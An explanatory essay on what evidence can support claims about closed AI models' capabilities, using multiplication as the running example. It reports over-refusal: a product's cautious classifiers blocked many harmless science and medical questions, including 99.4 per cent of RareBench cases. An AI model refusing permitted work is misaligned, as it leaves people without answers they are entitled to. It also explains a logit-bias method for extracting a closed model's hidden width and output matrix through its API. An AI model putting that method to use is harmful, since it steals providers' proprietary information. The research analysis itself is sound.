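# Evidence for capability claims about closed AI models

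## What is being claimed when someone says a closed model can do something?

People often make claims like "This model can multiply six-digit numbers" about closed models. The company behind a closed model sells its answers but keeps the model itself secret, so outsiders can judge it only by sending it questions and reading the answers. Whether those answers support the claim depends on what the speaker means by it. It can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

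### The model and the product around it

A *language model* is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A *token* is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word; a long number usually takes up several. To produce an answer, software picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, numbers (billions of them in most current models) that determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. Developers produce the weights by *training* the model, which means running it on examples while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on additional data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way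 of adapting a model to a task or making it more useful in general.

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, along with its tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and the code that runs it. They can then keep a fixed copy and look inside it. Outsiders can only query a *closed model*, either on a chat page or through an *API*, a programming interface that lets other software send queries. The provider keeps the weights, the training data and the surrounding software secret. The query is answered by a *product*, which consists of one or more models together with filters, tools and usually a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's text.

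### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a tester asks a closed model for 483,917 × 620,458, gets 300,250,173,986, and confirms it with a calculator. The tester can claim that the model gave a right answer once. A saved copy of the query and reply, with the date, is enough evidence for that claim, even if the provider has since changed the model or the answer was a fluke.

A score claim covers more than a single result. It says that the model solved, say, 940 of 1,000 stated problems. To support it, the tester has to choose the problems and the marking rule beforehand and report every attempt, including failures. Screenshots of successes can support claims about single results, but not a score. The tester should also record the conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, whether the model could write out intermediate steps, and whether it had a calculator. Even then, the score describes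 only the model's past performance on those 1,000 problems.

When people say "can", they usually mean that the model would also succeed on problems nobody has tried. This is a capability claim, and Bengio and colleagues build the conditions into their definition of the word: capabilities are what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". There are 900,000 six-digit numbers and therefore 810 billion ordered pairs of them, of which a test of 1,000 problems covers about one in 810 million. The rest is inference. For a model f, test problems x₁ to xₙ with right answers y₁ to yₙ, and an error measure ℓ that is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the score yields the empirical error

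(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

while the capability claim concerns the expected error, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], over every problem in the stated range. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the step from one to the other as ordinary statistical estimation, with conditions attached. The test problems must be independent of the model, which rules out problems that the developer used in training, and there must be enough of them. They must also come from the range that the claim covers. If the tester drew the 1,000 pairs at random from all 810 billion, 940 right answers put the success rate over the whole range between about 92.5 and 95.5 per cent, with the usual 95 per cent confidence and under the tested conditions. If the tester typed in whatever numbers came to mind, no such interval follows.

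*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all the questions the set's makers could have asked. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set, but the difference may no longer be significant once the analyst accounts for the set being only a sample of the possible questions.

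A mechanism claim is about how the model produces the answer. Someone may mean that the model does the multiplication with its own weights rather than a calculator, that it follows the steps of long multiplication, or that a certain architecture makes the calculation possible. More correct answers seldom settle such a claim, because different mechanisms can produce the same answer. The evidence has to show which components were involved and what the training data contained. Claims about inner workings also require measurements of the model's internal values.

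Sceptical claims vary in the same way. "It cannot multiply" may mean that the model gave one wrong answer or scored low, that it will fail across the whole range of multiplication problems, or that it lacks the machinery to multiply. A writer could draw any of these conclusions from the same transcript. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, makes a similar point about cognitive science, where researchers read the same experiment as a finding about a particular model, about what statistical learning can achieve, or about how people would respond.

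### How the worry arose

In early 2023, the difference became a practical problem for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software for human language. They usually compared a new method with a well-known existing system, the baseline, and for some time that had been BERT, a model anyone could download. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with almost no technical details. In the same month it announced the end of Codex, a closed model for writing code that nearly a hundred papers had relied on, as Blankvoort (2026) recounts in *The benefits of open-source AI*.

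In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers (2023) proposed that reviewers should not require comparison with a model unless it is "open and reasonably reproducible". Her standard of openness requires more than open weights. Users must be able to download the model, run it offline and pass it on, and the makers must document the training data of each version. A model is reasonably reproducible if its makers have published enough for someone with the computing power to rebuild it.

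Part of her case concerns papers reporting that a model does or does not do something. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, could play chess, though badly. Rogers wrote that this looks surprising in a language model, but if the training data included a great many chess games, the researcher has mainly discovered that the data included chess. Reports of failure give the company free material for fixing the published cases, which makes the model harder for the next researcher to examine. She also doubted that made-up problems would get around the secrecy of the training data, because the tester would have to be more inventive than everyone who had tried the product before, and would still need to know which part of the problem was new.

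The chess argument is stronger against claims about mechanism than against claims about capability. A model that learned chess from records of games, and now plays legal moves in positions it has never seen, can play chess. Its training undercuts the idea that the skill arose from general language learning, but the capability is in doubt only if the test positions themselves were in the data. Novelty is easier to establish for multiplication, since a freshly drawn pair of six-digit numbers is very unlikely to have appeared in any training set, and it is clear what is new about the problem. Rogers held that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for research purposes, yet she granted that GPT-4 showed what some unspecified mix of methods and data could achieve. Her argument against using such a model as a yardstick for other methods is hard to refute, but it does not apply to every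 claim about what the model did.

### Which research goals a closed model can serve

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, March 2026) replaces the general verdict with a breakdown by purpose. It uses "closed model" to mean the whole product and identifies three obstacles to learning from it.

The *versioning problem* is that a model's name may not always refer to the same model, because providers change and withdraw models, sometimes without notice. A result is then reliable only for the runs that produced it. The *credit assignment problem* is that an outsider cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from the language model or from another part of the product, such as a system prompt, a filter or a calculator. The *information restriction problem* is that a closed model returns text, and many research questions cannot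 be answered from text alone. The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' conclusions for six research goals.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: something produced this result at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Generating candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: what a model does with given inputs | Only in principle, if researchers can mitigate the versioning problem | Yes |
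| Comparison of models | Only in principle, if they can mitigate versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Interpretability from behaviour: explaining a model from its outputs | Only in principle, if they can mitigate all three problems | Yes |
| Interpretability from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or training code |

A claim that a model got one multiplication problem right belongs in the top row of the table, and a claim that it carries digits as a schoolchild does belongs in the bottom row. Scores and capability claims fall in between, and for these the table requires less evidence than the checklist that Michaelov and colleagues append for authors and reviewers. According to the checklist, text output can in principle be enough for a benchmark score. Text is enough for a claim that a model is generally capable of a kind of task only if the analysis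 is very careful and has a strong theoretical basis. Most such claims also need the model's output probabilities, and some need details of its design and training data.

"Only in principle" reflects a demanding standard. A provider would have to let users name an exact version, keep that version available and give assurances that it had not changed, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this. Their reasoning leaves room for a more modest claim. If the version did stay fixed, a researcher could evaluate or compare complete commercial products, but could not say why one did better. A researcher can report that "this product, queried in the first week of March, solved 940 of these 1,000 problems" without knowing whether the product will be the same in April or which component was responsible for the result.

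### What a text answer leaves out

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but the user of a closed model sees only the tokens that the software picked. Researchers use these probabilities to test for knowledge that may never appear in the model's replies. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. To test whether a model's predictions reflect what is physically possible, a researcher would compare the probabilities of "leaves", which is unusual but possible, and "water", which is impossible. The most probable word may well be a third one, and then the text doesn't show which of these two was more probable.

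Tests of grammar work in the same way. The tester takes two sentences that differ in one feature, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and checks which one the model rates as more probable. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

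log P(sentence) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it).

The probability a model assigns to a sentence is, by definition, how likely the model is to write it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives this as the reason for trusting a comparison of two sentences' probabilities. With a closed model, the tester has to ask the model which sentence is better. That is a different task, because the model must understand a question about language and report a judgement.

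Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's word probabilities directly with asking it questions. They tested six models both ways on four kinds of task, from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the more grammatical of two sentences, using three styles of question. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best performance. The further a question strayed from plain next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct measurement. They concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question correctly is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical rule. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its remaining models that had offered them. Some APIs still return probabilities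 for text the model itself wrote, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that supplies them for words the tester chooses.

With newer models, questioning sometimes works better than comparing probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested seventeen open-weight models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word carries the stress. Asked whom Phil gave a book to, for example, a person could reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" but hardly "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences gave better results than chance in every model, and better results than questioning in the small ones. But in some of the larger models, asking for a choice between the sentences worked better, by a wide margin in one model family, and reached 95.3 per cent accuracy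 in the best case. Pasternak suggests that this is because models rarely produce capitals or boldface unprompted, which lowers the probability of both sentences and makes the difference between them less clear. He checked this by marking the stress with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write, and accuracy fell more for probabilities than for forced choices.

So a text-only test may understate what a model has learned, or it may be the better measurement, and a tester needs the model's probabilities to find out which. Pasternak used them even for forced choices, scoring each item by the log probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", added up over both orders of the sentences. Replacing probabilities with questions may also favour closed models over open-weight ones. Michaelov and colleagues point out that large, heavily fine-tuned models are better at answering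 questions about language, and closed models are often of that kind.

Seeing only a closed model's text, and not its probabilities, limits tests of arithmetic less than tests of grammar, because a multiplication problem has one right answer and the text either contains it or does not. However, the tester cannot see near misses. If one digit in the reply is wrong, the right digit may have had a probability of 49 per cent or of one in a million, and the two cases suggest very different things about how close the model is to being able to multiply. Asking the same question many times gives a rough estimate of that probability, provided that the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Providers do not generally disclose how it picks them.

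## Why can the same answers come from different machinery?

Suppose a closed model has multiplied 1,000 random pairs of six-digit numbers and got every product right. A tester may still wonder what it would answer for untested pairs and how it arrives at its answers. Mathematicians and philosophers worked on both questions decades before language models existed.

### What a finite experiment leaves open

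Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, asked in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and noting the outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output. A simple vending machine works this way, with a state for each amount of money it has received.

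Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same outputs, although a further experiment would tell the two apart. For example, if the experiment took 1,000 steps, the second machine could copy the first for 1,000 steps and do something else at step 1,001. It would need enough extra states to count to 1,000.

Moore also proved that a finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows in advance a limit on the number of states. The proof requires that the machine can get from any state to any other and that no two of its states behave alike. The limit leaves only finitely many candidates, and the experimenter can choose inputs that eliminate the wrong ones. But even with ten states, two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are about 10²³ ways to fill in the table of what the machine does next.

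A language model that runs on a computer with finite memory and makes no random choices is a machine of Moore's kind, so a limit exists. The limit is useless in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of up to 100,000 tokens allow about 10^500,000 possible inputs. A tester needs stronger assumptions, for example that the model treats all pairs of six-digit numbers in much the same way.

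Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, described a similar gap for addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then asks how she knows that "plus" has always meant addition to her, and not another rule, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
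x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All her earlier sums fit both rules. Kripke's sceptic goes further and argues that no fact about her past, including what went on in her mind, settles which rule she meant. Someone testing a model needs only the simpler point that any finite set of right answers fits many rules, which give different answers in other cases.

A rule like quus is more plausible for a closed model than for a person. The model's behaviour may change once numbers reach a certain length, because the surrounding software may treat long numbers differently or the training text may contain few of them. Random sampling protects against this only within the range that the tester samples. If a product gave wrong answers for one per cent of six-digit pairs, a test of 1,000 random pairs would miss every error only about once in 23,000 tests. The same test gives no such protection for seven-digit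 numbers.

### The same answers to every question

Even a complete record of a system's answers would not show how the system produces them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who list every conversation people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

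Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he said it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had thought of every reply. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though he did not require that process to resemble ours. He wrote that it would be chauvinism to deny the intelligence of Martians who talked and traded with us but processed information quite differently. Similarly, a model that finds products by a method no person would use may still be able to multiply.

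A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This reply is harder to apply to arithmetic, because a complete table of products and a multiplying program give the same answer to every problem in the table's range.

Block also considered the objection that his machine could never exist. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

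Someone testing a real product has to consider whether a lookup table is feasible, which for arithmetic depends on the range of numbers. Each product of two six-digit numbers fits into 40 bits, so a table of all 810 billion products would take up about four terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. The table would be larger than the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, but the software around a model could consult it. For twenty-digit numbers, the table would need 8.1 × 10³⁹ entries, far more than anyone could store.

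### Five ways to print a right product

A closed model that correctly answers 300,250,173,986 when asked for 483,917 × 620,458 could have arrived at this in at least five ways.

When a model multiplies two numbers correctly, it may have reproduced an answer memorized from its training data. Or it may have used a general procedure, learned in training, that can multiply any two numbers up to some length.

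A third possibility is that the model uses a set of rules that each give part of the answer. The last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of each factor, so if the factors end in 17 and 58, the product ends in 86, because 17 × 58 = 986. Rounding gives the first digits. If the factors round to 484 and 620, ignoring trailing zeros, the product probably starts with 300, because 484 × 620 = 300,080. A large enough set of such rules may get some products exactly right and come close on others.

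The model may also write out its working in tokens. It multiplies 483,917 by 8, which gives 3,871,336, does the same for the other digits of the second number, and adds up the results. Each step is easy, and the text serves as the model's memory. Some providers hide this working from the user.

Finally, the product may pass the problem to a hidden calculator and copy the result. Block describes a similar case, in which a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence of his own intelligence.

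These mechanisms would behave differently on other problems or under other conditions. For each pair, the table lists an observation that could distinguish them and a reason it might not.

| Pair | Observation that could tell them apart | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers or general procedure | New problems with long numbers: only the procedure keeps succeeding | A real procedure may also break down beyond some length |
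| Stored answers or partial rules | Wrong answers to new problems: partial rules still get the last digits and the size right | The model may combine stored answers with a few rules |
| Stored answers or written working | A demand for the answer alone: stored answers survive it | The model may write hidden steps anyway |
| Stored answers or hidden calculator | New problems: only the calculator keeps succeeding | A complete table could cover short numbers |
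| General procedure or partial rules | Errors sorted by position: partial rules fail mostly in the middle digits, which depend on many carries | A faulty procedure may make the same errors |
| General procedure or written working | Number of tokens the provider charges for: written working needs more for longer numbers | The provider may not report hidden tokens |
| General procedure or hidden calculator | The same problems with tools switched off | An outsider cannot confirm that they are off |
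| Partial rules or written working | The same problems with and without room for steps | The model may use rules within each step |
| Partial rules or hidden calculator | Near misses: common with partial rules, rare with a calculator | The model may copy the calculator's result wrongly |
| Written working or hidden calculator | Results that are exact for about 16 digits and rounded after that, as some calculators give | Other calculators are exact at any length |

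General procedures and partial rules are the hardest to tell apart, partly because they differ in degree. Long multiplication is a set of rules about single digits, and it counts as general because together the rules cover every case. None of the observations rules out deliberate imitation, since a provider could program a calculator to make a model's typical mistakes. The observations are still useful because most providers have little reason to do so.

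### Studying models as psychologists study people

A teacher tests whether a child can multiply by setting her problems and marking the answers, without examining her brain. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more of AI researchers than of teachers or psychologists. Behavioural experiments can even expose a hidden mechanism. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, answered sums by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst had found, from behaviour alone, that Hans was reacting to small, unintended movements that people made when he reached the right number.

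In the nineteenth century, experimenters found that people could match any coloured light with a mixture of three others, though they sometimes had to add one of the three to the light being matched. Scientists inferred from this that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, and physiologists measured the receptors directly in the 1960s. A language model is in some ways easier to test than a person, because a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times, change a single word, and run each trial without the model remembering the last.

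For capability claims, this is a strong case. Pfungst's methods would work on a product that got its sums right only when the question hinted at the answer. But psychologists also rely on background knowledge when they infer a mechanism. We know roughly how much people can remember, so a child who solves twenty new multiplication problems cannot have memorised all 810 billion answers. Our shared biology provides a limit like Moore's limit on the number of states. Outsiders have no such limit for a closed model, because nobody outside the company knows how much it has stored.

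Without that shared biology, it is also less clear what a test measures. Researchers have given models questionnaires on personality and empathy, but Ong writes that many psychologists would reject the idea that an AI has a personality the way a person does.

A closed model's training history is also unknown to outside researchers, whereas a psychologist who trains a rat knows what it has learned in the laboratory. In a famous experiment, people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the same mistake. Ong points out that such errors may come from the training data, which could have included accounts of the experiment itself.

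A vendor can also edit its model in ways that have no parallel in research on animals. GPT models tended to add a happy ending when asked for a sad story in the first person, and Ong notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the models learned this from text or the company built it in. Rules about acceptable answers may also affect a study of a model's moral judgements. These last two problems are smaller with an open-weight model, especially one whose training data has been published.

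### When outputs reveal part of the machinery

The colour experiments worked because all light passes through a narrow stage, the three kinds of receptor, before the rest of the visual system can use it. Language models have a narrow stage near the end. The network first reduces everything it has computed about the next token to a *hidden vector* h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The length d of this list is the model's *hidden width*. A fixed matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the hidden vector into a list of raw scores, or *logits*:

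z = Wh.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose a toy model has a width of two, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a matrix W with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its logits are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂, so the third is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who collected enough outputs would notice this and could infer that the width was two without seeing W or h.

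The same reasoning works for large models. If the logits from n different prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The *rank* of Q is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a combination of the others. It cannot be greater than d, and it equals d if W and H both have rank d, which is nearly always true once n is larger than d. The experimenter can therefore find d by collecting logits until new ones are combinations of old ones. Rounding errors keep these combinations from being exact, so in practice the experimenter computes the singular values of Q, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop.

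In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open-weight models and got within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found a width of 757 instead of 768, and traced the difference to the model effectively using only 757 dimensions.

No commercial API that they knew of returned all the logits. Some, however, returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a number, the *logit bias*, to the logit of any token they chose. Suppose R is the likeliest token and the user adds a large bias B to token i, enough to bring it into the top five. If the API then returns the log probabilities y_R and y_i,

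z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B,

because the part that softmax adds is the same for both tokens and cancels out. Each query reveals four logits relative to R, and enough queries reveal them all.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of five of its models. The widths of ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536) cost one or two dollars each to recover, and those of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo widths. The researchers also recovered the matrix W for ada and babbage, up to a transformation that the outputs cannot determine.

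At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Using nearly 6,000 outputs, they found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than that guess. The width of babbage-002, 1,536, is a multiple of 512 but not a power of two, and the same is true of 4,608, which lies within the measured range.

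After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the method, both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Accounts differ on how far such restrictions now go. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reported that OpenAI's logit bias still allowed users to find the log probability of any token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities per token. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers now return only the log probability of the generated token and no longer offer logit bias.

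Ellis and colleagues showed that even this is enough for a rough estimate. They used strings of unusual characters as prompts, so that a great many tokens could come next, and sampled each prompt up to a million times. They then built their matrix from tokens that had appeared after many of the same prompts. Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average and exact for four. The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost roughly 1.2 million dollars at the GPT-4.1 price used by Chauvin and colleagues, three dollars per million input tokens. Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and parameters from the time a model takes to begin its reply, with average errors of around 50 per cent for models with at least three billion parameters.

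A provider could falsify such measurements. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden width of 1,024 by attaching random numbers to its hidden vector and adding matching columns to W, with little effect on its predictions. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes another defence, which alters the logits so that their rank no longer reveals the width. Without OpenAI's confirmation, even the exact 2024 results would have depended on assuming that its API returned genuine probabilities.

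A model with a width of 2,048 could multiply in any of the five ways. Experimenters can measure the width from outside because they know in advance that nearly all language models end with multiplication by a fixed matrix. Nobody knows of a similar fixed step that would let experimenters tell from a model's outputs whether it multiplies numbers by a general procedure or by a set of partial rules.

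## What else answers when you query a commercial model?

A hidden calculator is only one component that can shape a closed model's answer. The provider may also check the question for restricted topics, pass it to another model or withhold the reply. Each step adds to the credit assignment problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe.

### One query, step by step

If a tester types "What is 483,917 × 620,458?" into a chat page, the question may go through seven steps before a reply appears, though components differ between products.

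The software first adds the system prompt. If the prompt contains an instruction to work through long calculations digit by digit, the tester may credit the model with a habit that disappears without the instruction. A provider can also add instructions meant to prevent known failures. Anthropic publishes part of the system prompts for its Claude models, but as far as Michaelov and colleagues know, the prompts for most chat products are secret. Small changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, so a comparison of two products may reflect their prompts more than their models.

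Next, a *classifier*, a separate AI system that sorts text into categories, may check the question for topics the provider restricts. If it blocks the question, a tester who marks the missing answer as wrong will record a failure for a model that never received the question.

A product that gives access to a commercial model may choose between several models or several versions of one, so a tester may credit the wrong one. According to *Claude Fable 5 take two* (2026), by the security software company Endor Labs, the coding tool Cursor served a mix of "thinking" and "no-thinking" variants of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when the company tested the model through it. Endor Labs saw no sign that a different model had answered, but had not checked thoroughly enough to rule it out.

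A "thinking" variant writes out its working before it answers. If the product hides that working, a tester who sees only the twelve-digit answer to a multiplication problem may conclude that the model multiplies in a single step, when it wrote out the partial products first.

The model may also use tools. In 2023, Schick and colleagues reported that a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model alone, a finding that Michaelov and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. Schick and colleagues could measure the difference because they controlled both parts. Someone testing a closed product sees only the combined score, and may credit the model with arithmetic done by a calculator or with remembering a fact that a search tool found.

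The way the software picks tokens also affects the answer. Suppose the right answer is four tokens long, and the model gives the right token a probability of 90 per cent each time. Software that always picks the most likely token will print the right answer on every attempt, while software that picks at random according to the probabilities will do so on only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of attempts. A tester could easily mistake these for a reliable model and an unreliable one, although the weights are the same.

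The same weights can give different results on different systems, even when the software is set to pick the most likely token. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, asked models to work out what a hidden program does from examples of its inputs and outputs. They sent identical prompts to local copies of some open-weight models and to commercial APIs serving the same models. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the API returned an empty reply to 52 per cent of the queries, while the local copy always answered. Where both answered, the API was right half the time and the local copy 24 per cent of the time. For one of Google's Gemma models, the local copy did better, with 47 per cent right against the API's 18 per cent.

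Finally, a filter may check the finished answer and block it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 blocked replies to one set of specialist medical questions. Most were empty, but 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. Scoring those 39 as failures would miss an ability that the model had at least partly shown.

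### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Several of these steps affected the tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes it as one of two configurations of the same weights. The other, Claude Mythos 5, had some safeguards lifted and went only to selected partners. In Fable 5, classifiers screened for queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged queries instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, which meant they would also catch some harmless requests.

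Two testers could send the same questions to "Claude Fable 5" and measure different things, because the response depended on how they accessed the model. Anthropic's apps switched to the fallback automatically and notified the user. The API blocked the query by default and returned a reason, though developers could turn the fallback on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a log separate from the answer, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

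Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before the launch with the fallback switched on. It scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and ranked first. The product fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of the tasks, mostly science questions, so the score reflects both models.

The testing company Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API blocked so many questions on biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The Batch reported that this hardly changed the overall Vals Index, which went from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the score fell from 93.18 per cent (second place) to 55.56 per cent (94th). The difference of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered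 correctly after a refusal. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4 per cent of the questions itself and must have got at least 89 per cent of those right, so neither published score measures its knowledge of science.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks, developed with over 250 industry experts. The Batch reported that Fable 5's safeguards affected about 35 per cent of the tasks, with Opus 4.8 taking over partway through. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. On the diverted tasks, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent. Over all tasks, including those Opus 4.8 took over, the product passed 22.0 per cent and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 per cent. The combined score obscures Fable 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 on the tasks it was allowed to finish.

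The share of diverted tasks depends on the set-up as well as the benchmark. Anthropic reported a fallback in 20.9 per cent of its trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with different software and found some fallback in 27.6 per cent of trials. Opus 4.8 handled 12.9 per cent of the trials from start to finish.

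### Working backwards from a blended score

Let f be the share of tasks that the fallback model answered, b its score on those tasks, and a the chosen model's score on the rest. The score of the product is then

S = (1 − f)a + fb.

If S = 65, f = 0.1 and b = 60, then 65 = 0.9a + 6, and a = 59/0.9, or about 65.6.

Without b, the fallback model's score, the tester can say only that a, the chosen model's score, lies between 61.1 (if the fallback model got everything right) and 72.2 (if it got everything wrong). Without f, which describes how the tasks were split between the two models, the range is wider. If b is 60, an overall score of 65 could mean that the chosen model answered every task and scored 65, answered half of them and scored 70, or answered one in eight and scored 100.

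Vals AI published enough to do the calculation for a later model. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 23 of 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks involved a fallback, and counting them all as failures lowered the score from 85.02 to 79.03 per cent. Those percentages correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 attempts with a fallback succeeded (70 per cent), compared with 211 of the other 244 (86 per cent). The figures for *Agents' Last Exam* are less consistent. If 35 per cent of the tasks had a pass rate of 17.6 per cent and the rest 22.8, the total should be 21.0 per cent, not 22.0. The evaluators may have weighted or counted the tasks in another way.

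Even if a is known exactly, it is not the score that the chosen model would get on the whole test, because classifiers block questions by topic. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the API without a fallback, found this in MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Of the questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3 per cent came from the exam's basic science part, compared with 45.1 per cent of those it answered. Fable 5 scored 79.7 per cent with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6 per cent with refusals left out. Had it answered all 222 refused questions, it could have scored anywhere from 79.7 to 97.1 per cent. The upper end is more likely, because all three other models in the study correctly answered most of the questions that Fable 5 missed or refused.

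Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models wherever it answers. But they compare its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all the questions. A fairer comparison would use the same questions for every model. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, the product refused 99.4 per cent of the cases, leaving too few answers to judge the model.

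Anthropic could run the weights without Fable 5's added safeguards, so its results allow a rough check. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. If the 20.9 per cent of trials with a fallback had been a random sample, and Opus 4.8 had done them from the start, Fable 5 should have scored about

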